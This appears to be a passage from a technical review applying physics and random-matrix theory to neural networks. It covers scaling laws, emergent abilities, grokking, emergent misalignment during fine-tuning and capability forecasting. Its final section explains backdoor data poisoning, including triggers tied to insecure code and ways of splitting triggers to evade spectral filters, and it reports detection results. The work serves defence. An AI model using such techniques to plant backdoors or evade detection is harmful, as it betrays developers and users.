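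The data's covariance matrix and a polynomial decomposition of the labels were enough to predict the learning curves of kernel methods on CIFAR-5M (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and ImageNet. The method fails for kernels that are too narrow and for data that are far from Gaussian. It did worse on MNIST and tabular data than on more complex photographs. Three-layer networks whose features changed during training also learned these polynomials in the predicted order.

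Most of this evidence concerns kernels, and here too the full network did better. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the network gave 15.9% error, while its kernel gave 19.0%.

### Adding model size and training time

The formula so far assumes an infinitely wide network trained to completion. A real developer has limited computation and must divide it between a larger model and longer training. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added finite model size and finite training time to a kernel model. Their network uses N random mixtures of the kernel's modes, where N is the model size, and trains for time t. They solved the model with dynamical mean-field theory, and the main result follows from counting modes.

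Let the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b) and the target's squared coefficients as k^(−a). The weight beyond mode k is then about k^(−(a−1)). A model of size N can learn about N modes, so its loss is about N^(−(a−1)). Training learns mode k at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so by time t it has reached mode t^(1/b), and the loss is about t^(−(a−1)/b). (Very easy targets, with a above 2b + 1, follow a different law for size.) The amount of computation C is proportional to N·t. Neither limit should dominate, so the best division sets N ≈ t^(1/b), which gives

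t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)).

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the best use of ten times the computation is 3.6 times the training and 2.8 times the size, which lowers the loss by 40%. Simulations of the model matched these predictions. Hoffmann and others found a slight imbalance in the same direction, toward training over size, when they fitted curves to language models in 2022. The theory also explains why averaging several small models is a poor use of computation. Averaging removes the differences between the models but doesn't recover the modes that all of them miss.

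Bordelon and colleagues then measured a and b on a real image network. Its tangent kernel on CIFAR-5M had b ≈ 2.0, and the unexplained part of the labels fell as k^(−0.15), which gives a ≈ 1.15. With these values, the theory predicts that loss falls as C^(−0.05), so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Linearized versions of the network followed this prediction closely, but the same networks improved much faster than predicted when trained normally.

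*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) extends the model to networks whose kernel changes during training. The exponents improve only for hard tasks, meaning those whose training-time exponent in the kernel limit, (a−1)/b, is below 1. For CIFAR-5M this exponent is 0.15/2.0 = 0.075, so the task is very hard, which fits the large gain from normal training.

Noise from random batches complicates the rule for dividing computation. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) solved a similar model that sees each example once. They found four phases and three subphases, depending on how complex the data and the target are. The boundaries depend on whether model capacity, optimizer noise or the way the model embeds the features matters most. Each phase has its own scaling exponents, which they derived with proofs and checked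 numerically. No single rule therefore gives the best model size, even in this simple model.

### Predicting the exponent for language

Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the scaling exponents of realistic models from the data and architecture. They regard such a prediction as the decisive test for a theory of scaling laws. Several explanations predict power laws, including those based on the dimension of the data and on how networks pack many features into few neurons, so predicting a power law is weak evidence for any of them.

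*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two properties of text. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). With P training tokens, the measured correlation has a random error of about P^(−1/2), so the model can detect the correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than that. This is the usual random-matrix question of whether a signal stands out from sampling noise. The longest usable context is therefore about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Substituting this into the law for uncertainty shows that the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)).

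On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers of two types from scratch on different amounts of text, and the models' learning curves were consistent with both predictions. After rescaling by β and γ, the curves for different context lengths also fell on a single line.

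But the prediction relies partly on trained models, because counting long contexts is impractical. The estimate of γ comes from the losses of these models, including the largest in the series. Other architectures gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text, but estimating it still requires training a good model first. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use every token within its usable context. This seems to hold for transformers but should fail for kernels. The experiments reached usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000.

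*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (November 2026) reports that the information a stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length grows as a power of that length. This holds over three orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, and the exponents are between 0.56 and 0.66 for books and scientific documents. If uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), the exponent should be 1 − γ, so γ would be between 0.34 and 0.44, a little above Cagnetta and colleagues' values. The power law for uncertainty therefore seems to continue to much longer contexts, though this doesn't show that the learning curve also continues as a power law.

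*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) addressed model size instead. Its model predicts each token from the one before it, using fixed random vectors whose length represents the model's width. Token frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do in real text. The derived curves closely matched experiments on two collections of English text. The model is much simpler than a transformer because it uses only one token of context, and the analysis leaves out training to isolate the effect of limited capacity.

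### Forecasting

These theories predict loss, while safety planning depends on what models will be able to do. A smooth fall in loss is not enough to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. None of the theoretical papers above forecasts capabilities, and Bordelon et al. and Cagnetta et al. both write that their work has no societal consequences they need to highlight. No theory supplies the scaling exponents of the largest models, so forecasts that extrapolate those models' scaling laws have to take the exponents from fitted curves.

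Even a successful theoretical prediction would leave a forecaster with a wide margin of error. On WikiText, an exponent of 0.141 means that halving the removable loss takes about 136 times as much data, but the error bar of 0.025 gives a range from 65 to nearly 400 times. A few measured training runs would probably give a better estimate. Theory could help more by predicting where a fitted line will stop being straight, which a fit to earlier runs alone would not show. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, making the network larger stops helping once data are the limit, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect their law to fail when the usable context reaches the model's maximum context length.

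Simon, Dickens and colleagues suggest another use of their formulas in safety research. One could construct a small problem with an intended solution and a simpler, unintended one, and calculate which of them a kernel learns. They did not build such a problem, but they did calculate how steeply a learned function changes with its input. This steepness is related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. In kernel experiments on spheres of growing dimension, the formula matched the measurements, and the learned functions were not much steeper than the true ones. A common explanation attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the data, which suggests that learned functions should be much steeper in high dimensions. The result casts doubt on that explanation for one simple kind of kernel and data, but it doesn't identify what makes real image classifiers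 vulnerable.

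## Physics models of sudden gains in ability

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task may stay at chance while computation grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, compared its appearance to a phase transition, and concluded that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a dangerous ability could arrive without warning. Physicists have since derived sudden changes in simplified networks and calculated where they occur, which raises the hope of doing the same for real models.

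GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA could hardly do it until it had 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture was the cause and proposed a different one, but PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters.

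### How a test can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and only an exact match counts. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its expected score is that probability to the tenth power. A per-token accuracy of 50% gives a score of 0.1%, 80% gives 11%, 95% gives 60% and 99% gives 90%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 50% per-token accuracy would most likely score zero. Per-token accuracy can therefore rise steadily while the published score stays at zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

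"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tests whether sudden gains in ability come from the choice of metric. It first examines GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of exact matches. With exact matches and many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks if the model considers the right option most probable, and otherwise nothing. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when it was scored on the probability it gave to the right answer.

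Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent tasks the loss on the correct answers fell at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. They considered the choice of metric at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appear in classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct. But multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 30% to 49% still scores zero, while a further rise to 51% earns full marks.

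An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a jump in usefulness can be real even if nothing sudden happens inside the model. Forecasters could still use the argument about metrics by extrapolating per-token accuracy and calculating the exact-match score from it. For a new ability, they would need to know which smooth quantity underlies it and how many steps must all go right.

### Evidence since 2023

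Some sudden gains in ability don't depend on the metric used to measure them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and others compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found that abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics.

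In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute many sudden gains in ability to chance. They trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly. For example, if 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common outcome changes from failure to success.

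The two clusters remained under a continuous metric. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and after each reset continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, models in one cluster scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times as large consistently reached that level or better. Resetting layers is a substitute for separate training runs that takes less compute, and the ability tested is mostly answering in the right format. But if the result holds more widely, a theory can give only the probability that a particular training run will produce an ability, and developers usually train their largest models once.

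*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics and prompts and if researchers can identify an internal mechanism that small models lack. Solved models provide such mechanisms for networks whose behavior is simple enough to calculate.

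### Jumps and gradual transitions in physics

In a large system, the probability that an order parameter has the value Φ is roughly proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the size of the system and S is a smooth function that doesn't depend on d. The system is therefore nearly always close to the lowest point of S. Suppose S has two valleys and one is deeper by 0.01. The deeper one is 2.7 times as probable when d = 100 and 22,000 times as probable when d = 1,000. If a gradual change in conditions makes the other valley the deeper one, almost all the probability in a large system moves to it and the order parameter jumps. This is called a first-order transition.

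In a continuous transition, a single valley flattens and then splits, so the order parameter grows from zero. The magnet described earlier behaves this way, and just below the threshold, at T = 0.99J, m is only about 0.17. Such a system also recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it approaches the threshold, and this critical slowing down gives a warning of the transition. Just above T = J, each round of updates multiplies a small disturbance by J/T, so halving the disturbance takes about 7 rounds at T = 1.1J and about 70 at T = 1.01J. Before a first-order transition, the old valley can keep its shape, so this slowing may not appear. The system can also stay in the old valley after another becomes deeper, which is why very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

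### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but do badly on new data until much later, when their test accuracy rises quickly. Researchers call this grokking and first noticed it in networks trained on simple arithmetic. It can also occur as the amount of training data increases.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a jump for a network with one hidden layer in the rich regime. Each input is a list of d random numbers. The correct answer is the sum of a linear term and a smaller cubic term in the input's component along one hidden direction w*. Training uses weight decay and added noise of strength σ², and continues until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The trained weights then follow a known probability distribution, which can be used to calculate S.

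The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the overlap between a neuron's weights and the hidden direction. The control parameter is

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of neurons and σₐ² sets the scale of the output weights. More data or less noise raises u, and more neurons lower it. At small u, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At u ≈ 30.2, two valleys near Φ = ±1 become as deep as the one at zero, and some neurons move there. Only some move at first, because each aligned neuron reduces the network's error, and that error is what pulls other neurons into alignment. Similarly, when vapour in a closed vessel starts to condense, each droplet lowers the pressure and so slows further condensation. Once u is large enough, all the neurons align.

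Rubin and colleagues tested this on ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, starting with 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. With those settings, u = 30.2 corresponds to a noise strength of σ² = 0.18. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic part at about that value, and the change was sharper in larger networks. The measured distribution of overlaps matched the theory before and after the transition. A kernel method would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

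The paper also solves a second model, in which the network learns addition modulo a prime number, and finds the same three phases. It compares the results for this model with earlier experiments but reports no new ones. Both calculations give the amount of data or noise at which features change, but not the training step at which this happens. They also use an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, so they explain the sudden learning of a feature better than the long delay that makes grokking surprising.

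### Attention to position or to meaning

An attention layer can relate words by where they stand in a sentence or by what they mean. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, calculated which of the two a single layer should learn. Their sentences have two tokens, each a random vector of d numbers. The target output mixes the two vectors partly by their content and partly by fixed positions, and a number ω between 0 and 1 sets the positional share.

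The order parameters are m, the overlap of the trained weights with the vector that marks position, and θ, their overlap with the weights that define the target's dependence on content. The control parameter is α = n/d, the number of training sentences per dimension. When n and d are both large, the problem reduces to a few self-consistent equations, like the magnet's. They have a positional solution, with m > 0 and θ = 0, and a semantic one, with θ > 0 and m = 0. Below a threshold α_c the positional solution has the lower training loss, and above it the semantic one does. The threshold rises with ω, because it takes more data to detect the content when position matters more. The transition is first-order, because the best solution switches from one minimum of the loss to a separate one.

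In experiments with d = 1,000, networks trained by gradient descent came close to the predicted overlaps and test error. But Cui and colleagues started each network near the solution the theory predicted, which above the threshold requires knowing the target's weights in advance. From random starting weights, training could reach either solution or get stuck elsewhere. The theory therefore predicts how much data makes the semantic solution better, but not how much training needs to find it.

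### In-context learning

Language models can perform a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) studies how varied the training tasks must be for this to work. Each prompt contains example inputs x with their answers y = w·x plus noise, and the model must predict y for one more input. The hidden vector w, which has d entries, defines the task. If pretraining uses only k different vectors, the model might memorize them and identify which one a prompt uses, or it might learn to estimate any w from the examples.

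The order parameter is the error on new vectors minus the error on vectors from pretraining. The control parameter is κ = k/d, and the threshold is κ = 1. The reason is clearest when prompts are long, pretraining data are plentiful and there is no noise. The attention layer then recovers w almost exactly from the prompt and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Pretraining determines this matrix only in directions that the k training vectors span. When k is less than d, a new vector has on average a fraction 1 − κ of its squared length outside those directions, and the model misses that part. With d = 100, the extra error is 0.5 for 50 training vectors, 0.1 for 90 and zero for 100 or more. The extra error reaches zero with a kink but no jump, so the transition is continuous.

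The general formula comes from random matrix theory and covers noise, short prompts and limited data. Under those conditions the extra error falls roughly as 1/κ instead of reaching zero at κ = 1. Simulations with 100 to 140 dimensions matched the formula. Lu and colleagues didn't expect the exact formula to carry over to more realistic transformers, so in those experiments they tested only the scalings and the main qualitative predictions. One prediction was that test error peaks when the number of pretraining prompts reaches a certain multiple of d², and the peak did move with d² in several architectures. Raventós and others had already found a threshold in task diversity by experiment, so the theory explained a known effect.

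### Many small jumps

A model could gain each skill suddenly and still have a smooth loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total share of the unlearned skills, which is about n^(−α). This leads to power laws of the kind that engineers measure. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size N as N^(−α). If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples that use it, the loss falls with the number of examples D as D^(−α/(α+1)).

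To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network must determine whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of ones. Puzzle frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, with different puzzles learned at different network sizes and amounts of data, while the average loss followed the predicted power laws.

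The evidence for language is weaker. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) measures the loss on about ten million tokens in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. For some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but for most it improved at several. The paper suggests that predicting those tokens takes several skills, but notes that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation. The exponent of the loss curve, 0.083, implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as k^(−1.08). Grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients gave group sizes that fell as about k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Scaling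 Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skill frequencies from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

Michaud and colleagues point out that one could forecast when a model will learn an ability by estimating how often that ability helps to predict the training text. In their model, a skill that is ten times rarer than one already learned needs ten times as much data. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that statistics of single words, word pairs and word triples in the training text predicted when three Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, would acquire particular facts. These statistics are available before training, but the researchers made the comparison after the models had been trained. Word counts are also better suited to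 predicting when a model learns facts than when it learns abilities such as planning.

### Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes several attempts to treat this as a phase transition. Turner and others fine-tuned models with a minimal adapter, which changes a weight matrix along a single direction, and found that the direction responsible for misalignment forms within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch (2025) developed order parameters for such transitions. In their experiments, the model's behaviour changed well after the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, peaked. A developer who tracked the gradient norm could therefore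 get a warning while the model's answers still looked normal.

This counts as a use of physics for alignment by the standard set out at the start, because Arnold and Lörch ran their method on an alignment failure. But a peak in the gradient norm gives little indication of what kind of behaviour is about to change. The 2026 paper proposes a law for the delay between the peak and the change in behaviour, but states that nobody has derived rigorous bounds on this delay for alignment fine-tuning.

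The transition may also be less robust than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in response length. After they equalized the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper's findings also differ from those of Turner and others on how consistently the onset can be predicted. *Emergent Misalignment*, which examined a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint, suggests a plainer warning sign, since on medical data the model began to make things up before it showed malicious behaviour.

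Hennick and Corlouer proposed a different warning signal, a spectral quantity modelled on heat capacity. It relies on critical slowing down, so it suits continuous transitions. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) objects that they reported neither how early the signal comes nor how often it gives false alarms. One of Howe's spectral signals had appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but in a confirmation test it gave false alarms on new runs that never grokked. It was mostly detecting the experimenter's changes to training.

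### Forecasts made before the fact

No physics theory has yet predicted when a large language model would gain an ability. The solved models require a full description of the task, such as the direction w* or the dimension d of the task vectors. For an ability such as finding security flaws in software, nobody knows what corresponds to d, so nobody can calculate a threshold from κ = 1.

Forecasters have had more success by fitting curves. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Owen found in 2024 that computation predicts average performance on BIG-Bench but not on individual tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves to the best scores models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, then checks them on later models. Its S-shaped curves had a calibration error of 2.2%. Such curves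 can forecast progress on an existing benchmark, but only if earlier models have been scored on it.

Another approach looks for signals inside the network. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. In Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, this number collapsed and recovered about 49,000 training steps before the model learned a hard logical deduction task. Seven easier tasks showed no such early signal. The evidence is limited to one hard task, and the signal was found afterwards, in saved checkpoints of finished training runs.

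Howe's work on induction heads comes closest to a true forecast. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) had studied how batch size, context length and repetition in the data affect when these heads appear, and Howe wanted to predict when they would appear in each run. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler component that induction builds on, which attends to the previous token, formed about 975 steps earlier. Howe fixed a rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after this component, then tested the rule on new runs. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

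The rule failed in a language that gave the network another reason to attend to the previous token, because the precursor formed and caused a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Adding a condition on the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the precursor and induction, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion. The precursor appears about 84% of the way to induction, and a forecast based on this was right in all five new runs at another learning rate. The method needs no phase-transition theory, but researchers must know which component comes first. They know this for induction heads, where Howe found the same order in three families of public language models, but for very few of the abilities that worry safety researchers.

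## Finding poisoned training data by its spectrum

Developers may also be surprised by a behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to data on which someone else will train a model, often to install a backdoor. For instance, an attacker could publish web pages in which a rare phrase always comes before insecure code. A model trained on those pages would behave normally in tests, which don't contain the phrase, but write insecure code when a user's prompt contains it. Hubinger and others found in 2024 that a backdoor can survive later safety training, particularly in larger models. Finding the poisoned examples and training without them is therefore safer than relying on safety training to remove the backdoor.

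Random matrix theory suggests a way to look for a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, which are too many for people to read. The analyst runs every example through a trained network, records the activations of one layer (the outputs of its neurons), and computes their covariance matrix. If the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack, the matrix may have an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

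### Why poisoned examples share a direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied attacks on image classifiers, including one that causes planes to be classified as birds. The attacker takes photographs of planes, turns one pixel grey in each, and adds them to the training data with the label "bird". Only the pixel connects these photographs to their label, so training strengthens features that respond to it. In the network's later layers, the poisoned planes therefore all differ from real birds in a similar way. The signal was too weak when Tran and colleagues ran their detection method on raw images, where one pixel is a tiny change compared with the ordinary variation between photographs.

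Now suppose that clean activations have variance 1 in every direction, and that the trigger shifts an example's activations by a fixed vector μ. If a fraction ε of the examples with a given label carry the trigger, the mean of the whole group moves by εμ. Measured from this new mean, the clean examples are centred at −εμ and the poisoned ones at (1−ε)μ. The extra variance along μ is the average of the squared offsets:

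θ = (1−ε)·ε²‖μ‖² + ε·(1−ε)²‖μ‖² = ε(1−ε)‖μ‖².

The variance at right angles to μ stays the same. If 5% of the examples carry the trigger and the shift is 4 standard deviations, then θ = 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76, so the variance along μ rises from 1 to 1.76.

### When the spike becomes visible

Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, in which the data have noise of variance 1 in each of d directions, plus extra variance θ (the spike) in one hidden direction. With unlimited data, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be 1 + θ, and even a tiny spike would be visible. With n examples, the noise eigenvalues spread over the Marchenko–Pastur band, whose upper edge is (1+√γ)² with γ = d/n. A weak spike can remain hidden inside this band.

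To see where the spike ends up, split each example into its component along the hidden direction, which has variance 1 + θ, and its other components, which are pure noise. In a finite sample, the hidden component correlates with the others by chance, and these correlations push the top eigenvalue λ upwards. When d and n are large, λ satisfies

λ = (1+θ)(1 + γT(λ)),

where T(λ) is the average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) over the noise eigenvalues λᵢ. T is largest when λ is at the edge of the band, where the Marchenko–Pastur law gives it the value 1/√γ, and it shrinks as λ moves away. Solving the equation with the same law gives T = 1/θ. If θ is below √γ, the equation would need a T larger than 1/√γ, which no λ above the band can provide, so there is no outlier. If θ is above √γ, the outlier is at

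λ = (1+θ)(1 + γ/θ).

Its eigenvector v points only partly along μ. The squared cosine of the angle between them is

(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ),

which rises from zero at the threshold towards 1 for strong spikes. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector contains almost no information about the poison.

Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) that the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest only above this threshold, which is now named after them. Their proof covers Gaussian data with complex-number entries. Bloemendal and Virág worked out how the largest eigenvalue behaves close to the threshold for real-valued data in *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010).

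For a layer of 512 neurons and 5,000 examples with the same label, γ = 0.1024, √γ = 0.32 and the noise eigenvalues end at 1.32² = 1.74. If 5% of the examples carry the trigger, the spike is visible when the shift exceeds 2.6 standard deviations. If only 0.1% do, which is five examples, the shift has to exceed 17.9. With 5% poisoned and a shift of 4, the outlier is at about 2.00. The largest noise eigenvalue varies by only about 0.01 from one sample to another, so the outlier is clearly separate from the noise. The squared cosine between its eigenvector and the direction of the shift is 0.73, so along the eigenvector the poisoned examples are about 3.4 standard deviations from the clean ones instead of 4.

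### Filtering images

Tran and colleagues built a defence on this effect. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender takes the activations from a late layer, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and trains a new network on the rest. In the 512-neuron example, the defender would remove 375 examples, including about 215 of the 250 poisoned ones if the noise is Gaussian.

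Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In their 16 main experiments, the undefended network gave the attacker's label to between 74.2% and 99.9% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, this rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

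The paper's guarantee comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is corrupted, and doesn't use the random-matrix threshold. The filter is guaranteed to catch nearly all the poison if ‖μ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of the clean or poisoned activations in any direction. At ε = 5% this requires a shift of about 11σ, much more than the 2.6 at which an outlier first appears, but the guarantee holds for any distribution with that variance, given enough data.

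The condition on σ² matters because clean activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In the bird experiment, the two largest singular values of the clean activations were 1,194 and 1,116. With the poisoned planes added, they were 1,613 and 1,207. The method worked because the poison created the direction with the largest singular value, which an attacker can try to prevent.

One way to do so is to split the poisoned images into groups, give each group a different pixel as its trigger, and use all the pixels together when attacking the finished model. In the 512-neuron example, suppose each group's shift is still 4 and the shifts are at right angles to one another. With two groups, each spike is about 0.4, just above the threshold of 0.32. With three groups, each spike is about 0.27, so none stands out from the noise.

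*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) identified a more general weakness. Clean data often vary little in the poison's direction. Suppose that clean activations have variance 1 in most directions but only 0.0625 along μ (a standard deviation of 0.25), and that ‖μ‖ = 1. At ε = 5%, the total variance along μ is 0.0625 + 0.0475 = 0.11, so the top eigenvector points elsewhere. Whitening rescales every direction so that the clean data have variance 1 in it. The shift then becomes 4 standard deviations and the spike becomes 0.76, as in the earlier example.

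SPECTRE whitens the activations with an estimate of the clean covariance that a few poisoned points can't distort much. The best known guarantee for this kind of estimate requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations and ε = 5%, that is billions of examples, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per label. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the strongest directions before whitening and automatically chooses how many to keep. Keeping too few may lose the poison's direction, while keeping too many lets the irregular tails of the clean data spoil the estimate.

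Hayase and colleagues attacked the same type of network with images of trucks labelled "deer". The table shows how often the attack succeeded after retraining:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Method of Tran and colleagues | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per group | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
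| Three pixels, one per group | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the older filter made things worse, because it removed clean images and so raised the share of poisoned ones. It also failed with 250, although it had succeeded with that number in Tran and colleagues' experiments, which used other triggers and pairs of labels. SPECTRE succeeded in every test, but all the tests used CIFAR-10, and the defender had a good estimate of how many images the attacker had added.

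More poison does not always make detection easier. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), spectral scores were barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the dataset was poisoned. A randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one only 54.5% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the formulas above suggest a reason. The paper reports that half of the images in one class were poisoned. At ε = 50% the mean lies midway between the two groups, so their offsets from it are −μ/2 and +μ/2. These have the same square, so a squared score can't separate the groups, even though the outlier is at its largest.

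### Language models

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, applied the method of Tran and colleagues to models that write short descriptions of computer code. The attacker hides a trigger in the code that doesn't change what it does, and trains the model to respond with a fixed reassuring sentence. Le and colleagues compared 28 configurations of the filter, varying the model that supplies the activations, the number of top eigenvectors used for the score, and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. These are the success rates after filtering and retraining:

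| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual configuration | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same code every time | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Same code every time | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 5% | 0% | 0% |
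| Adapted to the surrounding code | 10% | 39% | 14% |

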